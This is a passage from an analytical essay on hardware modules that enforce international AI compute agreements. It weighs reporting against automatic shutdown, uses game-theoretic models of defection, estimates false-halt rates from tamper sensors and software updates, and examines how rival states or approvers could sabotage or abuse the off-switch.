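The penalty for getting caught is also uncertain. A host that can plausibly blame a faulty sensor or a cosmic ray may face no consequences. MIRI wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can count a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. States already presume the worst of such refusals in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such a rule, a host that stonewalled the investigation would face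 much the same penalty as one that inspectors had proved guilty.

An automatic shutdown penalizes a host without any finding of guilt, so the host cannot avoid the penalty by plausibly denying that it tampered. But innocent hosts also suffer the penalty whenever the module halts their machines by mistake.

History offers some support for relying on reports. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes how new methods of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War made a wider range of deals possible and helped bring about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Each side could inspect the other but could not switch off the other's missiles. However, both had strong reasons to want the treaty, and both kept other nuclear weapons they could use to respond to a violation.

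Gan's example shows that a safeguard can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. An honest pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats if its rival fails to answer in time. If the rival detects the breakout in time, the cheating country ends up in the open race. Cheating is therefore no better than an honest pause once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

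A verifier that trusts its rival to make this calculation needs no more monitoring than this. But a rival that cheated anyway, through overconfidence or because it valued winning more than the verifier had assumed, would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that figure to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country in Gan's example would accept. With the most monitoring either would accept, about half of all attempts would still succeed at the start of the pause, and more would succeed as the time for a response shrinks.

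### A host that doesn't mind being seen

Even a perfect detector, with a detection probability of 1, won't deter a covert adversary that would gain more from cheating than it would lose by getting caught. A government that expects to win the AI race might well decide to accept sanctions and a damaged reputation, as North Korea did to get a bomb.

A shutdown can still influence the host by reducing what it gains from cheating. The host was counting on its accelerators to win the race, and if they stop when it breaks the agreement, it must first find a way around the module or build a second set of machines. This is probably the strongest argument for a shutdown, and it doesn't depend on the module being unbreakable. If the host needs six months per data centre to break the module, the rest of the world has six months that it wouldn't have had with a report alone.

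Shutdown has another advantage when punishing the cheat would hurt the country doing the punishing. In Gan's model, the victim of a secret breakout responds by restarting its own AI programme, which reopens a dangerous race. It would be willing to do so under the milder risks of the main example. Gan also tries a harsher scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused and lose its position than respond, so its threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

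A report is of little use in those six months because the government that receives it has no response it is willing to make. Disabling the cheat's accelerators would not require the victim to restart anything. Gan does not model this option, but it would fill the gap in the harsher scenario. Even an operating licence, which depends on a human signature, requires much less of the victim, because declining to sign is easier than entering a race that will probably kill everyone.

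### When is it better to stay in the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model for comparing agreements that rely on verification with agreements that hardware enforces. Two rival blocs have joined an agreement, and each considers whether to defect, which means secretly breaking the rules in order to get ahead. Once the other side notices, both abandon the agreement and race. The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 and uses three other quantities:

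- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with continued cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A defector therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. Staying in the agreement is the better choice when

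*U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1*

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a world where winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. They base the 0.1 partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous. The product of the first two terms is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The agreement therefore holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, which means a rational defector would need odds of about three to one in its favour.

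The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and even a small head start might tempt a state to defect. Raising the probability of catastrophe to a third brings the limit back to 0.75.

Cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), not 1/U(W) as Aarne and Petrie state. If the defector is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1 and the condition for stability becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives the correct threshold. When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is one third and the published one is two thirds, so the paper understates how stable the agreement is. When winning is worth 3, the correct threshold is two thirds and the published one is one third, so the published formula would count some unstable agreements as stable. The error does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes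 from the main condition.

A bigger weakness, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, is that the model counts defeat as equal to catastrophe. Most governments would presumably rather lose to a rival than see everyone die. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, with the other figures unchanged, the limit would drop from 0.74 to 0.68. The model therefore makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are.

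### Why enforcement could make an agreement less stable

Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules are more likely to raise P(W|D), a defector's chance of winning, than to lower it, provided that verification can deal with the risks that led to the agreement. They think this even though enforced rules make defection harder. In a verification-based agreement, the modules report and both sides keep full use of their accelerators. If one side discovers that the other is cheating, it can drop its own restraint the same day. The defector has a head start only while it stays hidden, which keeps its chance of winning close to 0.5.

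In a ruleset-based agreement, both sides' accelerators block forbidden work. Suppose one state secretly bypasses the module and its rival finds out. The rival can't run the same forbidden work, because its own accelerators still block it. It must either develop its own bypass or persuade the approvers to sign a new ruleset, and the cheating state may be one of those approvers. The danger is greatest if the bypass exploits a software flaw present on every device, since the cheating state could then unlock all its accelerators at once. If it had to open each enclosure by hand, its advantage would grow more slowly.

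Gan's model illustrates how much such a delay could shorten a pause. In the main example, the two countries can sustain their pause until month 18.9 if a country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme immediately, until month 14.8 if restarting takes a month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Gan does not say what causes the delay, but having to unlock thousands of accelerators is an obvious possible cause.

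This argument applies to modules that restrict the workload, but it is weaker against a shutdown that only a broken seal can trigger. With that design, the victim of cheating could run any work it liked on its own accelerators without opening an enclosure, so the module would not hold it back. The cheat would lose any accelerator it tried to separate from its module. But the shutdown would not stop a host that left the seals intact and openly ran forbidden work.

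Enforced rules also help if an agreement collapses. Under verification alone, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted accelerators that they could switch to forbidden work right away. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. With enforced rules, honest states could not immediately join the race, and the collapse might be slower.

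In the model, the overhang makes the agreement more stable because it makes defection more frightening. If the overhang raised the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.25, the limit on P(W|D) would rise from 0.74 to 0.89. A government should be wary of relying on this effect for stability, because the model covers only whether a calculating state would choose to defect. It leaves out how bad the result would be if the agreement collapsed for some other reason, such as a false accusation or a change of leader.

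The other argument for enforcement is that some violations could be very fast. If a state could gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe by breaking the rules at scale for just a few hours, other states' freedom to respond in kind would be worthless. Aarne and Petrie accept that agreements based only on verification would then be unstable, but in April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible. That judgement depends on how quickly AI can turn computing power into a strategic advantage, so a verifier would have to keep reviewing it.

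Mistaken shutdowns weaken the case for enforcement. Suppose they reduce the value of cooperating from 1 to 0.9, because each side loses some useful computing and some confidence in the system. Defection is then the better choice once 1.35 × P(W|D) exceeds 0.9, so the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.67. A defector would need odds of winning of only two to one, instead of about three to one. To make up for this, the shutdown would have to reduce the first defector's chance of winning by a tenth. The figure of 0.9 is invented, and the real loss could be much smaller or much larger.

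### An automatic penalty in practice: Iran in 2025

No state has experience with hardware that punishes violations automatically, but diplomats have tried something similar. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions in return. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new penalties. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a procedure called snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

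Snapback resembles an operating licence that needs every approver's signature. The permission lapses by default, and a single party can prevent its renewal.

The process worked as designed once France, Germany and the United Kingdom started it with their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the Council's 15 votes. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September at midnight GMT.

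Snapback was a poor deterrent. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits openly in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, although the deal allowed only 3.67%. The IAEA reported the violations repeatedly, and in June 2025 it estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Despite these reports, the three European governments waited six years to use snapback, and they acted then largely because their power to do so would expire in October 2025.

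Other events make it hard to tell how much of this was the mechanism's fault. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, so Iran had already lost much of what it gained by complying. In terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, the value of cooperating had fallen well below 1 before Iran defected. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a far harsher penalty than snapback threatened.

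The threat of sanctions during the 30-day countdown may have had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, which Iran had suspended after the bombing. But after the sanctions came back, Iran declared that the agreement no longer applied, and the inspectors lost their new terms of access. If the approvers can reverse a halt, they could offer to do so in return for access, an option that permanent disablement would remove.

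Russia and China said that the renewed sanctions had no legal force. Hardware would differ most from snapback in this respect, because sanctions depend on many governments to apply them, whereas an accelerator without a valid licence stops whatever other governments think. However, an operating licence would not have prevented the Europeans' hesitation, because an approver must still decide to withhold its signature and may have the same reasons to wait. Only a shutdown triggered by the module's own sensors removes that decision, and it would do so whether the cause was a broken seal in a warehouse or a secret training run.

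## How often would a module halt machines by mistake, and what would that cost?

If no official has to approve a halt, a flat battery or a failed fan can cause a false halt, in which the accelerators stop although nobody has tampered with them or broken a rule. Industrial safety systems have the same problem. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* attributes it to fail-safe design, because a system that shuts down whenever a part fails or the power goes out will sometimes interrupt normal work.

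### What trips a tamper sensor by accident

The warnings that makers of bank security modules give their customers show which accidents to expect. IBM (2021) warns buyers of its 4769, a descendant of the 4758, that a sensor tripped "by tampering or accident" makes the card erase a key it needs to run, leaving it permanently inoperable. Losing battery power has the same effect, so customers have to connect a backup supply before changing the batteries. IBM also recommends shipping the card with bags of gel that steady its temperature.

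Other makers list similar causes. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* includes overheating, excess voltage and a failed clock among its tamper events. Entrust's *Physical Security* adds low battery voltage and sensor failure. According to Stripe's *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?*, the card readers that the payments company supplies to shops lock themselves permanently if they are dropped or get wet.

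Heat can cause a false alarm even when a sensor is working as designed. Warming an enclosure changes the capacitance that its sensing circuit measures, and the design in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) registers tampering whenever the temperature falls below −20 °C or rises above 100 °C. Designers can remove some other causes of false alarms. According to *Physical security of the HSM*, Entrust built one of its modules so that vibration and replacing the fans or power supply do not set off its tamper detection.

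Checks on the workload can also fail when no one has tampered with anything. A faulty chip sometimes gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If a verifier later repeats the calculation, the results won't match. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while the company was training its Gemini models.

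### Why laboratory tests give no yearly rate

The IBM, Thales and Entrust documents explain what triggers a module's tamper response, but not how often this happens in service. Laboratory studies measure false alarms, but their results are hard to convert into a yearly rate.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues put a radio sensor inside a desktop computer and had a robot push a thin needle through 250 holes in the lid. With the computer's fan off, they set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, and the sensor missed 24% of the insertions. When they turned the fan on, 83% of the readings from the untouched computer triggered false alarms. Raising the threshold got rid of these, but the sensor then missed 77% of the insertions.

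The researchers largely solved the problem with a panel that changes how radio waves reflect inside the case. After they tuned it to cancel the fan's effect, the sensor gave false alarms in 2.4% of readings and missed 20% of insertions. But a module takes readings all the time, and at one reading a second, a 2.4% false alarm rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports an earlier, longer test, in which researchers monitored a running server for ten days while its workload rose and fell. The sensor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm, and a version using transceivers that cost under $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. However, the absence of false alarms shows little about future reliability, because the researchers chose the threshold so that no reading from the untouched server would count as tampering. They also left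 shipping conditions, humidity, mechanical shock and gradual ageing for later work.

Ten days on one server is about 0.03 device-years (a device-year is one device running for a year). Showing that false trips happen less than once per 1,000 device-years would take far more testing. Under a standard statistical rule, if a test produces no false trips, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the device-years tested. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 device-years without a false trip, such as 3,000 modules running for a year or 36,000 for a month. Rival states could run this trial together before connecting the sensors to anything that stops an accelerator.

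### A worked example: why most alarms would be false

Until someone runs that trial, the rates have to be assumed. Suppose that:

- a state has 100,000 accelerators, each with its own module;
- each module trips by mistake once per 1,000 device-years;
- real tampering occurs once per 100,000 device-years;
- the sensors catch 99% of real tampering.

The fleet then has 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 false halts a year, or about two a week. Real tampering happens once a year on average and causes an average of 0.99 alarms a year. About 1% of alarms are therefore real (0.99 ÷ (100 + 0.99)).

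A sensor that caught every attack would barely change this result, because real tampering is so rare. Fewer false trips would help much more. If each module tripped by mistake only once per 100,000 device-years, about half of all alarms would be real.

The example treats attacks as isolated events, but a cheating state would probably tamper with many devices, so a cluster of alarms would be stronger evidence of tampering than a single one. If false trips were independent, five or more would fall on the same day only about once in 270 years. But false trips can share a cause. A failed cooling pump, for example, could overheat a whole row of machines at once, so an investigator would want to check the building's temperature records before accusing anyone.

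### Comparing false halts with ordinary breakdowns

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of accelerators even if each accelerator rarely raises one. *MCCL* (2026) illustrates this effect of scale with network links that last five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the first link would probably fail in less than half an hour.

Most large training runs are synchronous, so if one accelerator stops, the others have to wait. Each accelerator works on part of the model or the data, and they all have to exchange results before the next step can begin. To resume, the operators replace the stopped accelerator, reload the last saved copy of the model and reconnect the whole cluster.

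Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to ten minutes to recover. When recovery takes the full ten minutes, the cluster does useful training for only eight minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time.

Breakdowns were already frequent in 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. *Mycroft* (2025) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the same estimate.

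A hundred false halts a year would be a minor nuisance compared with these figures. A failure every 18 minutes adds up to about 29,000 a year, so the modules would increase interruptions by roughly 0.3%. If each false halt lasted ten minutes, the cluster would lose about 17 hours of training a year. Interruptions would double only if each module tripped by mistake about once every three and a half years.

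Better software reduces the lost training time further. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training a full copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its own group stops, and that group copies the current state of the model from the other groups when it returns. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

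The comparison assumes that the operators can replace the halted accelerator as they would a broken one. If they had to wait for a foreign inspector, they would need spares ready. A report-only module may cause the same interruption if its response also wipes the accelerator's secrets.

### What a false halt costs the owner

Restarting the training run may take minutes, but getting the accelerator back depends on how the module responds. Thales's security modules can recover from some events, whereas IBM's 4769 allows no such recovery. If the temperature leaves the range from −2 to 80 °C, a Thales module waits in reset until the temperature returns to that range. Thales's *Tamper Events* explains that, by default, a security officer can also clear a tamper alarm and put the module back into service.

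The size of the enclosure matters as much. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators sit in racks of 72, each sealed as a unit, and that clearing a reversible halt takes two days:

| Enclosure | False trips a year | Accelerators stopped a year | Reversible: computing time lost | Permanent: share of fleet destroyed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 100 | 100 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| One per rack, with the same rate per enclosure | 1.4 | 100 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
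| One per rack, with a rate 72 times higher | 100 | 7,200 | 0.04% | 7.2% |

If a rack-sized enclosure tripped by mistake no more often than a chip-sized one, the owner would lose the same number of accelerators, but in fewer, larger accidents. A rack would probably trip more often, though, because it has more wall to monitor, more cooling equipment and more moving parts. The last row shows the result if false trips rose in proportion to the number of accelerators in the enclosure.

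Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with support at the highest level. A reversible halt stays far below these limits in every row of the table, but permanent disablement does so only in the first two rows. In the last row, the owner would lose about a fifth of its accelerators over a three-year working life. If export controls prevented a state from buying replacements, it would lose more than their price.

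Large enclosures also make ordinary repairs harder. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. If those rates applied to each of the 18 server trays in an Nvidia NVL72 rack, between four and eleven trays would fail in a year. The operator could leave them unrepaired and rely on spares, or arrange for inspectors to be present when someone opens the rack. Every authorised opening is another chance for a mistake, for example if a technician starts work before the module receives the authorisation.

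### Should the sensors vote?

Chemical plants and oil platforms face the same choice between unnecessary shutdowns and missed emergencies. A common solution is to install several sensors and shut down when a set number of them trip. A "two-of-three" system shuts down if at least two of its three sensors trip, while a "one-of-two" system shuts down if either of its two sensors does.

Knowt's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a set of study notes, gives the standard simplified formulas for false trips. They use three quantities here:

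- λ is the rate at which one sensor trips by mistake, in this case once per 1,000 years.
- T is the average time it takes to repair a tripped sensor, in this case a week.
- β is the fraction of sensor faults with a shared cause that affects all the sensors together, in this case 5%.

The last column of the table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of attacks and that the misses are independent:

| System | Rate of false trips | False halts a year among 100,000 modules | Attacks missed |
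|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-one | λ | 100 | 1% |
| One-of-two | 2λ + βλ | 205 | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three | 6λ²T + βλ | 5 | 0.03% |

The term 6λ²T covers independent faults. Any of the three sensors may trip first, at a combined rate of 3λ, and one of the other two must then trip before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about 2λT. In the example, this would happen somewhere in the fleet about once in 87 years. It may be unrealistic to repair a sensor in a sealed enclosure within a week, but even if it went unrepaired for three years, independent faults would cause only about one false halt a year across the fleet.

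Nearly all of the five remaining false halts come from βλ, the faults that the sensors share. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type would not prevent these halts, because one overheated enclosure can make all the sensors give false readings. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* finds that shared causes account for most false trips in sensors and in the processors that combine their readings. The 5% is an assumption. The petroleum industry bases its figures on operating experience, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) compiled in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. The makers of a governance module would need to collect their own operating data.

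Two-of-three voting causes about 40 times fewer false halts than one-of-two but misses three times as many attacks. With good sensors, it still causes fewer false halts and misses fewer attacks than a single sensor. Voting makes detection worse when the sensors are poor. If each sensor missed 77% of attacks, as the radio sensor did with the fan running and the higher threshold, two-of-three voting would miss 87%.

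The formulas also assume that misses are random, which is reasonable when detecting gas leaks but not when an opponent can study the sensors. Using three different types of sensor reduces shared faults, but an attacker could then choose a method that only one of them detects. For example, a plastic needle might disturb the wire mesh without affecting the radio and light sensors, and the module would miss the attack because those two sensors would outvote the mesh. The independent triggers that Petrie and Aarne suggest would avoid this weakness.

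A designer could use both rules, so that one tripped sensor would trigger a report and two would trigger a halt. In the example, the verifier would receive about 300 single-sensor alarms a year, and the accelerators would have five false halts.

### One faulty update, every accelerator

Sensors mostly fail one enclosure at a time, but a software mistake can reach the whole fleet in an hour. On 19 July 2024 the company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its security software on customers' Windows computers. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already been affected. Many could not start up and download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one.

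AI clusters have had smaller versions of this problem. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug in storage drives made a growing number of them stop saving data. The bug helped make a previously negligible category of failures the second most common cause of interruptions, accounting for 18% of the total.

A governance module could halt machines by mistake whenever its rules changed. Suppose the approvers sign four updates a year, and each update has a 0.25% chance of wrongly halting all 100,000 accelerators. The chance of a mass halt is then about 1% a year. That averages 1,000 false halts a year, ten times as many as the sensors cause, although they would happen all at once after decades without a mass halt. If the module permanently disabled accelerators instead of halting them, the state would lose all 100,000.

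Petrie and Aarne suggest taking a majority vote among three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. This protects against a fault in one of them, but it would not prevent a mistaken halt if all three correctly followed the same faulty rule.

Releasing each update to 1% of the accelerators first would limit the damage to 1,000 machines. But both sides of an international agreement may want new rules to take effect everywhere on the same day, and if modules stop after missing an update, a gradual release has to finish before the modules still waiting for it stop. The CrowdStrike case also suggests that a halted module should still be able to receive a corrected ruleset, because otherwise someone would have to visit every halted machine.

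An outage at the server that issues operating licences could stop a fleet even if the rules contained no mistakes. Suppose each licence lasts a week and equal numbers expire each day. A one-day outage would stop about 14,000 of the 100,000 accelerators if hosts renewed licences at the last moment, but none if they renewed three days early.

### Alarms that nobody can explain

A module that only reports avoids most of these stoppages, but someone still has to work out what caused each alarm. Naci Cankaya, in the system overview for MIRI, calls this the attribution problem. A failed check does not show whether the host was cheating, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

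Meta's engineers can usually find a faulty server quickly, but finding out why it failed can take much longer, even though the machines are their own. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In a training job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly taken on enormous values.

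Inspectors from a rival state would know the machines less well and have less access to them. They may not be able to learn the cause of an alarm from the module either. Two of Thales's alarm codes are for tamper events whose cause the module cannot determine.

Cankaya describes two ways ambiguous alarms can undermine an agreement. If the verifier accepts technical excuses, cheating becomes safer. In the worked example, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about ten from year to year, so a host that tampered with ten devices a year could hide within the normal variation. If the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, it would falsely accuse its rival about twice a week, and the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

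His remedy starts before deployment, with tests that identify the typical false alarms and their causes. Both sides would then know what a failing battery or an overheated sensor looks like, and the host would find it harder to invent an excuse. The agreed disclosure and investigation steps would deal with any remaining alarms.

Those investigations are the main drawback of false reports. A hundred alarms a year could mean a hundred visits by foreign inspectors. Each visit would take up the host's time and give a rival another look inside its data centres. Inspectors who had found an innocent cause 99 times might also examine the next case less carefully.

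In return, the verifier can gather more evidence before it acts. Suppose an inspection detects real tampering 95% of the time and wrongly finds it in 5% of false alarms. Of the 101 or so alarms in a year, the inspection would find tampering in about six, and be right about one of them. If a device also failed a second, independent inspection, the probability that it had been tampered with would rise to about 78%. An automatic halt comes at the first alarm, when that probability is still 1%. The second inspection adds much less if it repeats the first one's mistake, for example because both teams mistake the same heat damage for tool marks.

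## Could a rival trigger the shutdown deliberately?

A module that can stop thousands of accelerators is a tempting target for a rival that wants them stopped. Estimates of accidental halts don't include this risk. Petrie therefore sets a second security goal for his embedded off-switch. Besides preventing unauthorised use, it should not let anyone exploit it to block legitimate use.

### Who could cause a halt

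Several people could stop machines whose owner has broken no rule. They differ mainly in how many machines they can reach and how hard it is to recover:

| Who causes the halt | Machines at risk | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| An insider with physical access | The enclosures the insider can reach | Inspection and reset, or new hardware if the disablement is permanent |
| The maker of a compromised module | Potentially every module from that maker | Finding the flaw, then correcting or replacing the modules |
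| An approver that refuses to sign | Every machine that needs its signature | Negotiation |
| Someone who destroys the licensing keys | Every machine that accepts only those keys | A backup key, if one exists |
| Someone who cuts communications | The machines that depend on that connection | Repairing it, or delivering licences another way |

An insider could damage a machine that has no module, but adding one might let them permanently disable everything in the enclosure by disturbing it slightly. The owner would then have to explain why its machines showed signs of tampering. Stopping a large fleet this way would be hard because the insider would have to reach each enclosure in turn.

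The maker of a module could do far more. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing or making the module might plant a flaw that disables accelerators on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow the host's AI development without anyone suspecting the module. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent.

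To catch such flaws, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices and taking detailed images of the chips. If 1,000 devices had the flaw, there would be a 63% chance of picking at least one, though inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw. Aarne and Petrie also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, so that a cheat couldn't buy a batch it had weakened. Random assignment would also stop a saboteur from sending a flawed batch only to its rival. A saboteur that put the flaw in every device would endanger its own machines too, unless it could choose which ones to trigger.

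A rival could do the most lasting damage by destroying keys. Petrie's circuits recognise only the public keys that the manufacturer built into the chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the matching private keys, nobody could issue another licence, and a halt meant to be reversible would become permanent.

Cutting communications takes longer to have an effect, because the chips keep working until their licences run out. If licences lasted for days, most outages would be repaired before the chips stopped. But in Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a power cut would cancel a licence that had days left. If the connection was also down, the machines couldn't restart until someone delivered new licences by another route.

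### An approver that no longer needs permission

An approver can cause a halt by refusing to sign, which requires no secret access. Normally this would hurt the approver too. Suppose states A, B and C must all sign each new ruleset, and rulesets expire. If A refuses, its own machines eventually stop along with everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie describe how this restraint could fail. Suppose A secretly frees its own accelerators from their modules. It could then refuse to sign and let the ruleset expire, which would lock down B's and C's machines while its own kept running. Any bypass would give A a head start, but the shutdown would also deprive its rivals of the machines they need to catch up. A could do this without breaking a module if it had enough chips that never had one.

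A's refusal is powerful only because rulesets expire, but without an expiry date, a host could avoid any new restriction by never installing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month at first, so that approvers can correct bugs quickly, and longer ones once the software is stable.

Renewing well before the expiry date would give B and C some warning, as it does with binding commitments. But the same margin would let a host keep using the old rules after the approvers had agreed on stricter ones.

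Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to make it easier to extend a ruleset than to change it. All the approvers would have to sign new rules, but a smaller number could extend the current ones. B and C could then keep their machines running without A. But A could still veto any new rules that would free them to respond.

### How many signatures should an extension need?

The number of signatures determines who can stop the machines and who can secretly keep outdated rules in force. With three approvers, the options are:

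| Signatures needed | Who can stop the machines by refusing | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two together | Any two together |
| Three | Any one approver | Only all three together |

If one signature is enough to extend the ruleset, A can't threaten the others with a shutdown by withholding its own, since B or C can sign alone. But suppose all three agree on stricter rules after discovering a new danger. A could publicly sign the new ruleset, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The machines there couldn't detect that newer rules existed.

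If all three must sign, A can't do this without help, but it can stop everyone's machines by refusing. Requiring two signatures prevents any single approver from doing either. However, A and B could then threaten to withhold an extension unless C made concessions, though this would also put their own machines at risk because the extension covers everyone. If operating licences named individual devices, A and B could sign for each other and cut off only C.

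If *k* of *n* approvers must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the machines by refusing, and *k* can keep old rules in force by signing. These two numbers add to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of approvers, making hostage-taking harder makes evasion easier. With five approvers and a threshold of three, either abuse would need three conspirators, so if three of the five were close allies, they could do both.

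Adding approvers also makes it harder to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that when everyone must consent, the approver most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can be. A supermajority vote would be faster, but it could impose a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state. Petrie and Aarne's design also allows an update to change who may approve later updates, so a large enough majority could remove a state as an approver. Major powers would probably insist on enough votes to block such changes.

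For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states. A host would then lose the use of its machines only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects A, B and C from each other, since each can license its own machines, but the licences also can't restrain any of them. The licences would mainly control chips held by thieves, or by smaller states that had lost the support of all three.

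The one-signature rule also makes it harder to reassure rivals about missing chips. A government could report chips lost and secretly sign licences for them. Its rivals would want proof that it had issued no such licences, and Petrie and Aarne think that proof would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and won't sign two conflicting extensions. They leave the details to further research. Modules could also attest to which ruleset they are running, but this wouldn't help with chips that a government claims to have lost. Ansari finds that proposals to share the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions still lack detailed designs.

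### What the other defences cost

A module could respond only to its own sensors, with no remote commands and no expiry dates. A saboteur would then have to reach each enclosure, and no approver could stop a machine by refusing to sign. But the verifier could no longer stop stolen chips whose seals were intact, and hosts could keep using outdated rules. The maker could also still plant a flaw that stops the machines at a set time.

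If a device pairs a processor from each bloc and locks when they disagree, neither bloc can use a hidden flaw in its own processor to approve forbidden work. But either bloc could then stop the device by making its processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne warn that using processors from different makers may increase the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

A majority vote among three processors, each from a different maker, would still work if one maker sabotaged its processor, but two rival blocs would need to find a third maker they both trusted. If that maker secretly sided with one bloc, together they could outvote the other bloc. Redundant parts also cost more, although Aarne and Petrie think that raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would not necessarily make the proposal unworkable.

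Longer licences protect against lost connections and give approvers more time to settle a dispute, but they also delay the response to a real violation. A host with a three-month licence could complete a 90-day training run even after the approvers had decided to stop it.

Petrie would store encrypted backups of the keys in several places, which makes it harder to destroy them all. But each backup gives a thief another target, and a thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences. He suggests requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. This makes a single theft less useful, although the machines would stop if too many parties lost their keys. He also suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, which would limit the damage to one batch but leave more keys to guard.

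A limit on how many machines can halt at once would reduce the damage from almost any kind of sabotage. If no more than 1% of a fleet could halt in a day, officials would have time to notice an attack and intervene. But the limit would also protect a cheating host, because stopping the whole fleet would take 100 days, longer than the 90-day training run. A host could break thousands of seals on the same day, knowing that most of its machines would keep running. The limit therefore suits expired licences and faulty updates better than broken enclosures. It would also be hard to enforce, because the modules would have to count halts across a network that the host controls.

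### Could a mutual off-switch keep the peace?

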